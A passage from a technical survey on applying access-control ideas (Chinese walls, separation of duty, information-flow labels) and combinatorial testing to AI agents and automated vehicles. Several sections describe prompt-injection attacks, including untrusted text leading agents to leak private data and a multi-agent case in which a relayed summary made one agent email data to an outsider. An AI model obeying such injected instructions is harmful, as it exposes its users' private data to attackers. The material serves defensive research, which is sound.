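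Brewer and Nash make a similar point about the Bell-LaPadula model, the standard military scheme of their day, which gives files and users fixed security labels. Assigning each analyst one of the 27 selections with one company per class can imitate the wall, but the analysts can then no longer choose their companies. The labels also fail when a manager wants an analyst to take over a sick colleague's client, because they show which files the analyst was allowed to open but not whether the analyst has opened a competitor's.

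A firm needs at least as many analysts as there are companies in the largest class, and free choice can mean it needs more. In one of the paper's examples, five analysts cover five car makers, but all five have also chosen Oil Company A, so nobody can open Oil Company B's files.

The wall also has to restrict writing, because users can copy information between files. Suppose one analyst works with Oil Company A and Bank A, and another with Oil Company B and Bank A. If the first copies Oil Company A's plans into Bank A's files, the second can read them there, although neither has opened a forbidden file. Brewer and Nash therefore let users write to a company's files only if they can read no other company's confidential data. Data disguised so that nobody can identify the company is exempt.

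This closes the gap but severely limits what users can write. Kessler (*On the Chinese Wall Model*, 1992) observes that under the original rule, a user can write to only one object, and only early on. Kessler's alternative lets conflicts of interest change as data moves, which adds more walls but restricts writing less.

### Separation of duty

Separation of duty divides a sensitive task among several people so that nobody can commit fraud alone. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, give the example of buying goods, which involves placing the order, recording the invoice, checking the delivery and authorising payment. A company might require at least three people for the four steps, and forbid the same person from both placing the order and authorising payment.

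A dynamic version of the rule keeps a history of each purchase. Anyone with the right training can perform any step, but whoever placed a particular order cannot authorise payment for it. A static version keeps no history and instead limits the permissions people hold, so that no group smaller than the required number of people has all of them. The two versions aren't quite equivalent, because under the static one Bob could place an order, lose his permission to order, gain permission to pay, and then pay for his own order without ever having held both permissions at once.

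The static version can also be hard to check. Suppose a task needs n permissions and at least k people. The company has to make sure no k − 1 people hold all n permissions between them. Li and colleagues prove that this problem is coNP-complete, which means a violation is easy to confirm once found, but no known method quickly rules out violations in every case. The difficulty comes from the number of groups. With 100 employees, a two-person rule requires checking 100 individuals, a three-person rule 4,950 pairs, and a six-person rule about 75 million groups of five. Most real policies need only two or three people, so the result matters less in practice.

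Companies usually take a shortcut based on roles. In role-based access control, permissions belong to roles such as "accounting" or "warehouse", and employees are assigned roles. The company declares certain roles mutually exclusive, and software can quickly check that nobody holds two of them. However, Li and colleagues also prove that determining whether these exclusions achieve the intended separation is coNP-complete, even in the simplest case, where each exclusion covers two roles and the policy only prevents one person from holding every permission. Moving a permission from one role to another can also make a previously sufficient exclusion inadequate.

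The same methods can divide a task among AI agents, but they offer less protection. Separation of duty relies on a second person being unlikely to make the same mistake or join the same fraud, but two copies of one model that read the same malicious text may well both follow its instructions.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", warns in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) against giving an agent three things together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, an attacker can use prompt injection to make it fetch private data and send it out. Willison is particularly worried about users who combine tools from different suppliers, because no supplier sees the whole combination.

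Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea from theft to other harm. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change state or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three must have supervision, such as human approval. The name comes from a 2019 guideline for Google's Chromium browser (Willison, 2025, *Chromium Docs*). Under that guideline, programmers should choose no more than two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

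The trifecta and Meta's rule each accept seven of the eight combinations of their properties and reject only the one with all three.

| | Neither B nor C | B only | C only | B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Without A** | accepted | accepted | accepted | accepted |
| **With A** | accepted | accepted | accepted | rejected |

The two tests still give different results for some agents, because Meta defines B and C more broadly. Suppose an agent reads incoming email and can open and delete private files, but cannot send anything out. It passes Willison's test because it cannot leak the files, but it fails Meta's.

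Willison (2025) welcomed Meta's rule in *New prompt injection papers* but objected to one cell of the table. He points out that an agent with untrusted input (A) and the power to change things (C) can do harm even without private data (B), yet Meta's diagram originally labelled that pair "safe". Forbidding the pair would leave six accepted combinations, and the rule would become ¬(A ∧ C), so property B would no longer matter.

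Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers every sensitive system, not only private data. An agent without B can act only where mistakes don't matter much, such as in a sealed test environment. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk". The reply is consistent, but the rule then depends heavily on how developers classify systems. A developer who reads B as "private data" will approve an agent that takes instructions from strangers and controls factory equipment.

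Another objection is that the most useful assistants need all three properties. An email assistant has to read messages from strangers, search the user's inbox and send replies. Meta proposes narrowing one property rather than removing it. The assistant might read mail only from trusted senders, or send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. Meta concedes that this approach suits some agents poorly, such as those that run in the background, where asking a person is disruptive. It also concedes that users may approve warnings without reading them.

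The argument for such a blunt rule is that attempts to detect malicious text have done badly. Willison describes a study by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere that tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the defences were originally reported to stop almost all attacks, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The Rule of Two doesn't depend on recognising an attack, so a cleverer attack doesn't defeat it in the same way.

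The Rule of Two limits what an agent *can* do, so it needs no record of what the agent has done. Meta allows an exception that depends on history. An agent may start with internet access but no sensitive data, then switch to internal systems with communication disabled. It will have had all three properties by the end of the session, but it can no longer send anything out once it has private data. The switch must be permanent, because an agent that regained communication could complete the attack.

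### Labels that stay with the data

A record for the whole session doesn't show which data went into a message. In the supplier example, the agent may have written the email entirely from the public website, and the two-entry rule would still block it. More precise systems attach a label to each piece of data and copy it to everything derived from that data. *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls* (Sandhu, 1992) applied ordered labels of this kind to Brewer and Nash's policy.

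Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present a system from Microsoft called FIDES. One part of a label lists who may read the data, and another records whether it comes from a trusted source. When the agent combines two pieces of data x and y, the result keeps only the readers they share:

readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

If Ann, Bea and Carl may read one document and Bea, Carl and Dan another, only Bea and Carl may read a summary of both. The summary counts as trusted only if both documents do. Before each tool call, a policy engine checks the labels against two rules. An action with consequences must come from trusted data only, and a message may go only to people who may read everything in it.

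In a simple agent, the model's input at every step includes its whole history, so each new output takes on the labels of everything before it. After step 5 in the supplier example, the history is untrusted and only the purchasing department may read it, so the email at step 12 breaks both rules.

FIDES avoids this by keeping restricted data out of the model's sight. When a tool returns something that would make the history's label more restrictive, the software stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. Suppose the user asks for a summary of three emails, sent to a colleague on Slack:

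1. The agent reads the emails, which go into a variable.
2. It asks a second model, which has no tools, to summarise that variable. The summary goes into another variable.
3. It sends the second variable to the colleague without having seen either text.

Untrusted text ends up in the message but doesn't affect whether the message is sent or who receives it. The software still checks that the colleague is allowed to read the emails.

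Sometimes the agent's next step depends on what a variable contains. FIDES can then restrict the second model to a fixed type of answer, such as yes or no. An attacker may be able to reverse the answer but can't fit new instructions into it, so a policy may allow the agent to act on it. This protection is weaker if the agent asks many questions, because twenty yes-or-no answers together can encode about a million different messages.

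With suitable rules, FIDES stopped every attack in the AgentDojo benchmark. Under the same kind of strict enforcement, it completed more tasks on average than a simple agent, by 8% with GPT-4o and 16% with OpenAI's o1. With the checks turned off, its extra machinery reduced completed tasks by 6.3%. The labels follow only the data itself, so they miss what an agent's actions reveal. If an agent contacts a lawyer whenever it finds a certain clause in a contract, the contact reveals something about the contract even if the message includes nothing from it. Costa and colleagues chose not to close this gap because that would essentially mean banning any publicly visible action after the agent has read something private.

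CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, fixes the steps before the agent reads any untrusted text. A planning model uses the user's request and descriptions of the tools to write a short Python program for the whole task. A second model, which has no tools, processes the untrusted text. The software that runs the program tracks where each value came from and can check that origin at every tool call. In the supplier example, the website can affect the wording of the email but cannot add a step that copies the memo into it.

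The drawback of CaMeL is that its planning model has to write code for data it hasn't seen. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, in which a group of agents carries out professional tasks. They used five models, from Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to Claude Fable 5, and first had to add full descriptions of what each tool returns. CaMeL still lowered the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, so it may continue to shrink as models improve.

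Other designs relax parts of this approach. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) lets a model that handles untrusted data keep its tools, but restricts which ones it can call after reading that data. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes FlowSeal, which logs which private records the agent has read. When the agent tries to send something, ordinary code classifies the destination, and a checker compares the outgoing text with all those records. This should help the checker recognise a paraphrase or coded reference that a filter that checks only the message would miss. The agent cannot alter the log, but the checker works from a prompt, so it can probably still misjudge a text.

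### Prerequisites confirmed earlier

Earlier steps can also make an action permissible. For example, an "only together" rule applied across several steps can let a customer-service agent change an account only after it has identified the customer, checked eligibility and obtained consent.

*PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) converts a company's written policy into a graph in which each node is a step with a condition for completing it. Before each reply to the customer, a separate model checks the conversation against the graph, starting from the saved position. It stops at the first unmet condition and gives the agent its next step. A tool must confirm facts such as eligibility, but the model can take the customer's own choices from their messages. Ordinary code saves the position in the graph, so tracking it doesn't depend on the agent's memory of the conversation.

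If the agent tries to change an account too early, the software removes the call and sends the agent a correction, but only once per customer message. If the agent ignores the correction and repeats the call, the call succeeds. PolicyGuide in this form therefore only guides the agent, and a company that needs a firm prohibition would have to block every early call.

Kang and colleagues tested PolicyGuide on customer-service tasks with GPT-5.4. They compared it with an unguarded agent and with PolicyGuard, which reads the whole conversation but acts only when the agent proposes a change. The table shows the share of tasks in which the agent succeeded on all four attempts.

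| | No guard | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Airline** | 46.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| **Retail** | 59.6% | 60.5% | 61.4% |
| **Telecom** | 19.3% | 20.2% | 61.4% |

The large gain in telecom makes sense, because 54% of that policy's requirements set an order of steps, compared with less than 5% in the other two. Many of the steps are instructions to the customer, which a check on account changes does not cover. PolicyGuard did better on airline tasks where the right response was to refuse a change, with 100% against 91.7%. A check at the moment of action is enough when the prerequisites can come in any order.

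Further tests on 40 telecom tasks suggest that the improvement comes from the saved position. The success rate was 25.0% for the unguarded agent, 32.5% with the graph in the agent's own instructions, and 35.0% with a separate model checking the plain policy text. Combining the graph, the separate model and the saved position raised it to 67.5%.

### When the record fills up

Labels for secrecy and trust become more restrictive as data accumulates, and ordinary processing never loosens them. Suppose a company has 50 employees and each document is open to a random 80% of them. After reading ten documents, an agent can share a summary of them with about 50 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 5 people. Real permissions overlap more than random ones, so the number would fall more slowly. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the end result label explosion, in which every piece of data carries every label and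 the labels no longer distinguish anything.

Much of the excess labeling arises because nobody can see exactly which inputs a language model used, so the safe assumption is that it used all of them. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs flow into a result and drops the labels of the rest. On AgentDojo, it removed more unnecessary labels than seven alternative methods, and the difference was statistically significant for six of them. It kept the labels in almost all attack cases, and no attack got past a rule based on trust. But the estimate can be wrong, so this approach gives up some of the certainty that makes labels attractive.

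*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests labels that measure how much information an output carries about each source, not only whether it carries any. A person could also approve the release of particular data, which is the agent's equivalent of Brewer and Nash's disguised files, but approval requests become more frequent as labels accumulate.

### Fresh sessions and divided work

The simplest way to clear the record is to start a new session. Meta's rule applies to one session at a time, and a new one begins with no private data or malicious text in the agent's context. This is safe only if nothing carries over from the old session. If the agent saved a note after reading an untrusted website, and the next session treats the agent's own notes as trusted, any malicious text in the note returns without the label marking it as untrusted. Analysts who leak information through a shared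 bank's files exploit the same kind of gap. The remedy is again to control writing as well as reading, in this case by storing the label with the note.

Role-based access control has a similar weakness. Some systems forbid a user to activate two conflicting roles in the same session, but as Li and colleagues point out, the user can do half the task in one role, log out, and finish it in the other. Brewer and Nash also anticipated this problem. They insist that the record belongs to the human user, because otherwise an analyst could read two competitors' files by opening them in different programs. For AI agents, this suggests keeping the record for each task or owner rather than each session.

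Dividing the work among agents can hide a forbidden combination even without a reset. Suppose one agent reads websites and has no private data, while another has private data and can send email but never opens a website. Each agent alone satisfies the Rule of Two. If the first passes its findings to the second as instructions, the pair has all three properties.

Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One agent queried a database that contained malicious text, a coordinator summarised the result, and a third agent sent the summary on Slack. The database agent and the coordinator treated the text as untrusted data and kept to their plans. But the coordinator put the summary inside its request to the third agent, whose planning model read the request as coming from its user and added a step that emailed the data to an outsider.

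Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that if a group of agents has any tool that returns untrusted data, and the agents can pass tool results to one another in their requests, then some task will let that data change another agent's plan. Their solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into instructions, which may not contain anything that came from a tool, and separate variables, which hold all the tool data. The variables keep their labels and stay hidden from the receiving agent's planning model.

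They tested this on a version of AgentDojo that splits the tools among several agents, and ran 949 attacks on each model. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

| | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4.1** | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite** | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| **Claude Fable 5** | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
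| **GPT-5.5** | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Protecting each agent separately stopped all but about nine attacks, all of which crossed from one agent to another in this way. An attacker who knew about this gap would probably succeed more often, because the benchmark wasn't written to exploit it. For anyone already using CaMeL, closing the gap with multi-CaMeL lowered task success on AssetOpsBench by only a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

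The case for accepting CaMeL's greater drawbacks is less clear for a company using GPT-5.5, because no attack in this test succeeded against that model even without protection. But the attacks were fixed in advance, and *Language-Based Agent Control* reports that OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, consistently got around GPT-5.5's defences. The tests show that untrusted text couldn't change the agents' plans. They used CaMeL without rules about private data, so they don't measure how many more tasks would fail if the software also had to check who may read each message.

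## How fast do conditional rules and their tests multiply?

Each added attribute multiplies the number of situations a vehicle or an agent can meet, and there are far more of these than anyone could write down or test. The rules for its operating domain don't have to multiply as fast. Each new forbidden combination may add one rule or double the number of rules, depending on how the author writes them. The number of tests needed depends mainly on how many conditions must coincide to cause a failure, and on how often the failure happens when they do.

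### Forty entries and a million situations

An operating domain might have ten attributes with four possible values each. For example, rain could be none, light, moderate or heavy, and an agent's data could be public, internal, confidential or secret.

- An independent list needs a yes or no for every value, which makes 10 × 4 = 40 entries.
- A value pair takes one value from each of two attributes, such as heavy rain and darkness. There are 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 ways to choose the attributes and 4 × 4 = 16 ways to choose their values, so there are 45 × 16 = 720 pairs.
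- A value triple does the same with three attributes. There are 10 × 9 × 8 / 6 = 120 ways to choose them and 4³ = 64 ways to choose their values, so there are 7,680 triples.
- A situation fixes all ten attributes, so there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 of them.

A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each item would finish the list in seven minutes, the pairs in two hours and the triples in 21 hours. Reviewing every situation would take 364 eight-hour days. An eleventh attribute would add only four entries to the list and 160 pairs, but quadruple the number of situations.

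### How little a list can express

A non-empty list permits at least one of the four values of each attribute. That gives 2⁴ − 1 = 15 choices per attribute, so ten attributes have 15¹⁰ ≈ 5.8 × 10¹¹ such lists. A domain can include or exclude each of the 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 situations separately, so there are 2^1,048,576 possible domains, a number with 315,653 digits.

Rules about pairs can describe many more domains than lists can, but still only a vanishingly small share of the total. An author can forbid or allow each of the 720 pairs, which gives at most 2⁷²⁰ domains, a number with 217 digits. No other notation does much better, because n bits can distinguish at most 2ⁿ domains. Most domains therefore need about a million bits, as many as a table with a yes or no for every situation. That table takes up only 128 kilobytes, but it is too long for anyone to review.

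Almost all of these domains are useless. One chosen at random might permit a vehicle to drive in light and heavy rain but not in moderate rain, and do the reverse on another type of road. Real restrictions can usually be described briefly because they have a few causes, such as long stopping distances or the need to keep data confidential. The count shows that lists leave out nearly every conceivable domain, but how often they leave out a useful one depends on whether conditions interact in practice.

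### Exclusions add up, permitted lists multiply

An author can describe the same domain by excluding forbidden combinations or by giving several permitted lists and accepting any situation that fits at least one. Suppose a vehicle must not drive in rain at night. That takes one exclusion rule or two lists, one without rain and one without night. Now suppose it also must not drive through roadworks on a motorway. The author adds a second exclusion rule, but the two lists become four:

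| | Leave out motorways | Leave out roadworks |
|---|---|---|
| **Leave out rain** | list 1 | list 2 |
| **Leave out night** | list 3 | list 4 |

Each list has to give up one condition from each forbidden pair, and there are 2 × 2 ways to do so.

Fewer than four lists won't work. A rainy day and a dry night are each permitted both on a motorway without roadworks and on a city street with roadworks, which makes four permitted situations. By the exchange test, a list that accepted any two of them would also accept a forbidden combination, such as a rainy night, so each situation needs its own list.

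By the same argument, k forbidden pairs that share no attributes require k exclusion rules or 2ᵏ permitted lists. Ten attributes can form at most five such pairs, which require 5 rules or 32 lists. Ten such pairs involve twenty attributes and require 10 rules or 1,024 lists.

Excluded pairs that share an attribute can require far fewer lists than pairs that don't. If a vehicle must avoid nine pairs, each combining night with one value of a different attribute, the author needs nine exclusion rules but only two lists. One list covers all situations other than night, and the other covers night without those nine values.

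A single cautious list also excludes a much larger share of permitted situations when there are several separate forbidden pairs. One forbidden pair leaves 15 of the 16 value combinations of its two attributes, and the best list that avoids it keeps 12 of those 15, or 80%. With five separate pairs, there are 15⁵ = 759,375 permitted situations, and the best list keeps 12⁵ = 248,832, or 33%. An author might reasonably accept the loss from one forbidden pair but find that, with five, the list prevents the system from operating in most permitted situations.

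Permitted lists are sometimes shorter than exclusion rules. Suppose an agent may make a payment only if both managers of at least one of five departments approve it. Each manager's answer is an attribute with four values: approved, refused, pending or absent. Five permitted lists describe this domain, one for each department. Each exclusion rule would have to name, for every department, one manager who has not approved, so covering all the forbidden payments would take 2⁵ = 32 rules. The numbers match those in the vehicle example because the forbidden payments have the same structure as the permitted situations there.

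Exclusion rules are also easier to change than the equivalent lists. If an update lets the vehicle handle light rain at night, an author with five exclusion rules edits one of them, while an author with 32 lists has to check them all, because each list leaves out either rain or night.

A definition can use exclusions and still be restrictive, meaning that it accepts only what it lists. Its writer can list the permitted values first and then subtract combinations. In *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) write a restrictive ODD in a configuration language from Apple. They point out that default values and templates can reproduce the effect of removing elements from a complete set, so the ODD's writer specifies only the values that have no default or need to differ from it.

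### Role explosion

Companies saw the same growth in access control long before they used AI agents. In role-based access control, an employee gets the combined permissions of all their roles, like a union of permitted lists. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as SP 800-162, explains why roles become unmanageable. For example, access to medical records may depend on an employee's location and whether they have had recent data protection training. Roles don't capture either condition, so administrators have to create many narrow roles with few members, which is known as "role explosion".

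A hospital with ten jobs, four sites and a yes-or-no training requirement could need 10 × 4 × 2 = 80 roles, and four shifts would raise that to 320. Under attribute-based access control, a policy engine checks the relevant attributes at the time of each access request. One of the guide's examples lets all nurse practitioners in cardiology view the records of heart patients. A new nurse with the right attributes gets access without a new rule. The requester can also be an autonomous program, so the approach extends to AI agents.

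Hu and colleagues make a good case that attribute rules are easier to maintain, but they don't measure the savings, and they say the guide does not weigh the alternatives. They also warn that a large organisation needs infrastructure to manage attributes, which can become complex. A short rule decides as many situations as the roles it replaces, so a company that replaces 320 roles with one rule has less to write but can still get any of the same 320 cases wrong.

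### Covering arrays

At one minute per test, a single simulator would need two years to run all 1,048,576 situations. Testers need far fewer tests if each failure depends on only a few attributes, because every test covers many small combinations of values. A covering array is a set of tests in which every combination of values for a chosen number of attributes, such as two or three, appears at least once. That number is called the strength of the array.

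Four tests cover every pair for three yes-or-no attributes:

| Test | Rain | Darkness | Roadworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | no | no | no |
| **2** | no | yes | yes |
| **3** | yes | no | yes |
| **4** | yes | yes | no |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of yes and no, but no test combines rain, darkness and roadworks. The vehicle described earlier, which can handle any two of these but not all three, would therefore pass every test. Finding that fault requires an array of strength three, which for three attributes means testing all eight situations.

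Covering every pair of values instead of every combination saves more tests as the number of attributes grows. One example in *A Tutorial on Sim-ATAV* (2019), which describes a tool for testing automated vehicles in simulation, has four starting speeds for the car, three positions and four pedestrian speeds. Covering all pairs takes 16 of the 48 possible tests. *Combinatorial Testing* (Bryce, Lei and colleagues, 2010) gives an example with twenty attributes of five values each. These have about 95 trillion combinations, but as few as 45 tests cover every pair.

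Ten attributes with four values each produce 720 pairs of values, and each test covers 45 of them, so at least 16 tests are needed. Sixteen would be enough only if no pair appeared in more than one test, which is impossible here. *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (2019) gives 21 as the exact minimum for seven such attributes, so ten need at least 21. Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues (2010), in *Covering and radius-covering arrays*, found an array of 24 tests for twelve attributes, and deleting two columns leaves an array for ten. The minimum for ten is therefore between 21 and 24. For triples, Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, report an array of 151 tests.

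| Strength | Combinations to cover | Combinations in each test | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 40 | 10 | 4 |
| **2** | 720 | 45 | 21 to 24 |
| **3** | 7,680 | 120 | 64 to 151 |
| **4** | 53,760 | 210 | at least 256 |
| **6** | 860,160 | 210 | at least 4,096 |
| **10** | 1,048,576 | 1 | 1,048,576 |

In general, the number of tests is roughly proportional to vᵗ log n, where n is the number of attributes, v is the number of values of each and t is the strength. Going from ten attributes to twenty squares the number of situations but adds only about 30% to the number of tests. Raising the strength by one multiplies the number of tests by about four. A tester can therefore add attributes without needing many more tests, but has to be careful about splitting them into more values or testing larger combinations.

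Random tests are less efficient. A given pair has a 1 in 16 chance of appearing in a random test, so 24 random tests would miss about (15/16)²⁴ = 21% of the pairs. Kuhn and colleagues say that covering all the triples at random takes over 900 tests. That figure seems cautious, because about 600 tests would cover every triple half the time, and 900 would do so more than 99% of the time.

### How many conditions it takes to cause a failure

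The right strength depends on how many conditions must combine to cause real failures. NIST began to investigate this in 1999, after testers had used pairwise testing for years without knowing how many failures it missed. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA system for scientific data and compared them with earlier studies of other software. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* later added network security software and TCAS, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. The table shows the percentage of failures caused by a given number of conditions or fewer.

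| Software | 1 condition | 2 conditions | 3 conditions | 4 conditions | 5 conditions | 6 conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Medical devices** | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| **Browser** | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| **Web server** | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| **NASA database** | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| **Network security** | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| **TCAS** | not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | 100 |

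Testing every pair of conditions would have triggered between 53% and 97% of these failures, and testing every triple would have triggered between 74% and 99%. No failure needed more than six conditions. The pattern is encouraging, but the data have weaknesses. Only 109 of 342 medical device recalls had reports detailed enough to count the conditions. Researchers planted the TCAS errors. Some browser and server reports were unclear about which conditions mattered, so those counts may be too high.

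The samples may also be biased in the other direction. A failure enters a database only after somebody has noticed and described it, and failures that need eight conditions are rarer and harder to diagnose. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* partly answers this objection by citing studies in which tests of four to six conditions found every fault that exhaustive testing found, but it doesn't guarantee that such tests will find all defects.

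Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo argue that such tests can replace exhaustive ones if the variables have a small set of discrete values and the software's behaviour does not depend on complex sequences of events. Rain, light and speed do not meet the first condition, so testers have to divide them into bands and assume that the system behaves the same way throughout each band. An agent's behaviour often does depend on complex sequences of events. An agent with ten tools can make 10¹² different sequences of twelve calls, not counting the arguments, and a leak like the one in the supplier negotiation depends on what the agent did earlier.

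The NIST pattern may not hold for neural networks, because it probably results from how ordinary programs branch. A faulty branch, such as "if pressure is below 10 and volume is above 300", fails when its conditions are met. Kuhn and colleagues cite a count of 7,685 branching expressions in aircraft software, of which 74% involved a single variable and 98% no more than three. A perception network has no such branches for rain or darkness. It computes its output from thousands of pixels at once, and a language model does the same with all the words in its input. Either may still fail mostly under one or two adverse conditions, but the NIST studies are not evidence for that.

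One early result suggests caution about relying on pairwise tests, even for conventional AI. NASA's Deep Space 1 probe carried an expert system that planned spacecraft operations without human help. According to Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, pairwise tests found over 80% of the bugs that led to incorrect plans or no plan, but only about half of those in the planning engine and its interfaces.

The pattern should carry over much better to policy engines, because they are ordinary programs with explicit conditions. An array of strength three covers every combination of values for any three of its attributes, so if those attributes include the tool, data class and recipient, one test will try to email confidential data to an outsider. The written rule also determines whether the engine should block that call. For the model behind the engine, somebody has to decide what a good response would be in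 each test, which may take more work than generating the tests.

### Coverage of operating domains and agents

Researchers have applied covering arrays to driving for several years. *ComOpT* (2021) describes an open-source tool that divides an ODD into categories, generates tests that cover every combination of k categories, and runs them in a simulator on Apollo, Baidu's driving software. The tool also searches maps for places that fit a combination, such as T-junctions with pedestrian crossings. In the tests, Apollo hit crossing pedestrians and failed to make simple right turns. The right-turn failures may not have depended on a combination of conditions, so some of the benefit probably came from testing more varied roads.

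*A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) lists other examples, including tests of three-way combinations for lane changes. For vehicles that use machine learning, *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) combines covering arrays for discrete attributes with an automated search for failures over continuous ones. Testers therefore don't have to choose a few speeds in advance and hope that the failure occurs at one of them.

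A test set can get a high coverage score even if it misses an important combination of conditions. *WM-Cov* (2026) rates driving tests on six dimensions, one of which is the ODD, and adds a score for selected pairs of dimensions. Because the ODD is a single dimension, the score reflects whether rain and darkness occurred together only if the ODD's categories combine them. The final score is a weighted average of category coverage and pair coverage, so a test set that covers every category but only 60% of the selected pairs scores 80% if the two have equal weight.

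*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) argues that an ODD is too complex for the tree structures that car makers commonly use to plan tests. A probabilistic model can record how often conditions occur together. A covering array ignores this frequency and counts a rainy night and a sandstorm in a tunnel as one pair each. Frequency is a good guide to which failures will do the most harm in total, although a rare combination may still be the most dangerous.

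Coverage measures for agents are mostly cruder. *AgentAssay* (2026) defines tool coverage as the share of an agent's tools that ran at least once during testing, so tests that use three of ten tools score 30%. Sending one harmless email is enough to cover the email tool. *AgentAssay* measures the variety of inputs separately, as boundary coverage, and also measures coverage of paths, states and models.

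*Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) examined developers' tests for agent harnesses, the ordinary software that surrounds the model. It checked whether the tests triggered every outcome at decision points that depend on the model's output. Code that handles tool calls had the best coverage, but the tests fully covered only 63 of its 165 decision points and never reached 64 of them. Tool calls have a fixed format, which may make them easier to test than decisions that depend on a long conversation. Even so, most of these decision points had not been tested for every outcome individually, let alone in pairs.

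### Tests when some combinations are forbidden

Forbidding a combination can increase the number of tests. Suppose the vehicle in the four-test array may no longer drive in rain and darkness together. Test 4 is now outside the domain, but it was the only test of rain without roadworks and the only test of darkness without roadworks. The tester has to replace it with two tests, one on a rainy day without roadworks and one on a dry night without roadworks. The array now has five tests, even though the domain has shrunk from eight situations to six.

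The loss is larger with ten attributes, because a test that contains one forbidden pair also contains 44 other pairs. Deleting the test may leave several of those pairs untested. Generators such as NIST's ACTS therefore accept constraints and build an array that satisfies them. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) gives an example in which constraints reduce 36 combinations to 34.

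Rules can also forbid pairs that none of them mentions. Suppose a vehicle may drive at night only on lit roads, and may use motorways only where they are unlit. It can then never drive on a motorway at night. A test generator that treats this pair as permitted will search for a valid test that doesn't exist. A solver can find such pairs.

Tests inside the domain don't show whether the system respects the boundary. To check that, testers have to create forbidden combinations, preferably one at a time. If a test breaks two rules and the policy engine blocks the call, the tester can't tell whether both rules work. Near misses, in which one condition of a rule is absent, are also worth testing to check that the engine doesn't block too much. The rule about confidential email needs one forbidden call and three near misses: a different tool, public data and a colleague as the recipient.

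A rule with k conditions needs about k + 1 tests, so five rules with two conditions each need about 15. The number of tests grows in proportion to the number of rules, so checking that an engine applies its exclusions takes fairly little work. Finding out whether the vehicle or agent performs well everywhere the rules allow it to act takes much more.

### Failures that happen only sometimes

Testing each combination once makes sense for a program that fails every time the conditions for failure are met. But a car that misses one pedestrian in a hundred on rainy nights will probably pass a single rainy-night test. If a failure occurs with probability p in each independent run, the chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the tester needs enough runs to bring (1 − p)ⁿ down to 5%.

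| Failure rate under the pair | Runs needed for that pair | Total if the 24-test array is repeated |
|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 29 | 696 |
| **1%** | 299 | 7,176 |
| **0.1%** | 2,995 | 71,880 |

Agents vary from run to run in the same way. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran 949 attacks on GPT-5.5, and none succeeded. If those attacks were independent and typical, the result would rule out a success rate above about 0.3% with 95% confidence. But an attacker who can try thousands of times may succeed even if the rate is lower than that.

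Repetition also removes most of the advantage of a covering array. About 6,000 random situations, fewer than the 7,176 runs in the table, would almost certainly include every pair at least 299 times. They would also vary the eight attributes outside each pair, while the repeated array would only repeat the same 24 situations. Covering arrays are best for finding faults that appear reliably, such as a missing rule in a policy engine, and random or targeted sampling is better for estimating how often a model fails.

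Occasional failures also make it harder to work out which combination to forbid. A failed test with ten attributes contains 45 pairs, any of which might be responsible. Kuhn and colleagues eliminate every combination that also appears in a test that passed. But if rainy nights cause a failure only one time in a hundred, they will appear in many passing tests and be wrongly eliminated. The tester instead has to compare failure rates over many runs with and without each suspected pair.

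## How can a large set of conditional rules be checked and kept small?

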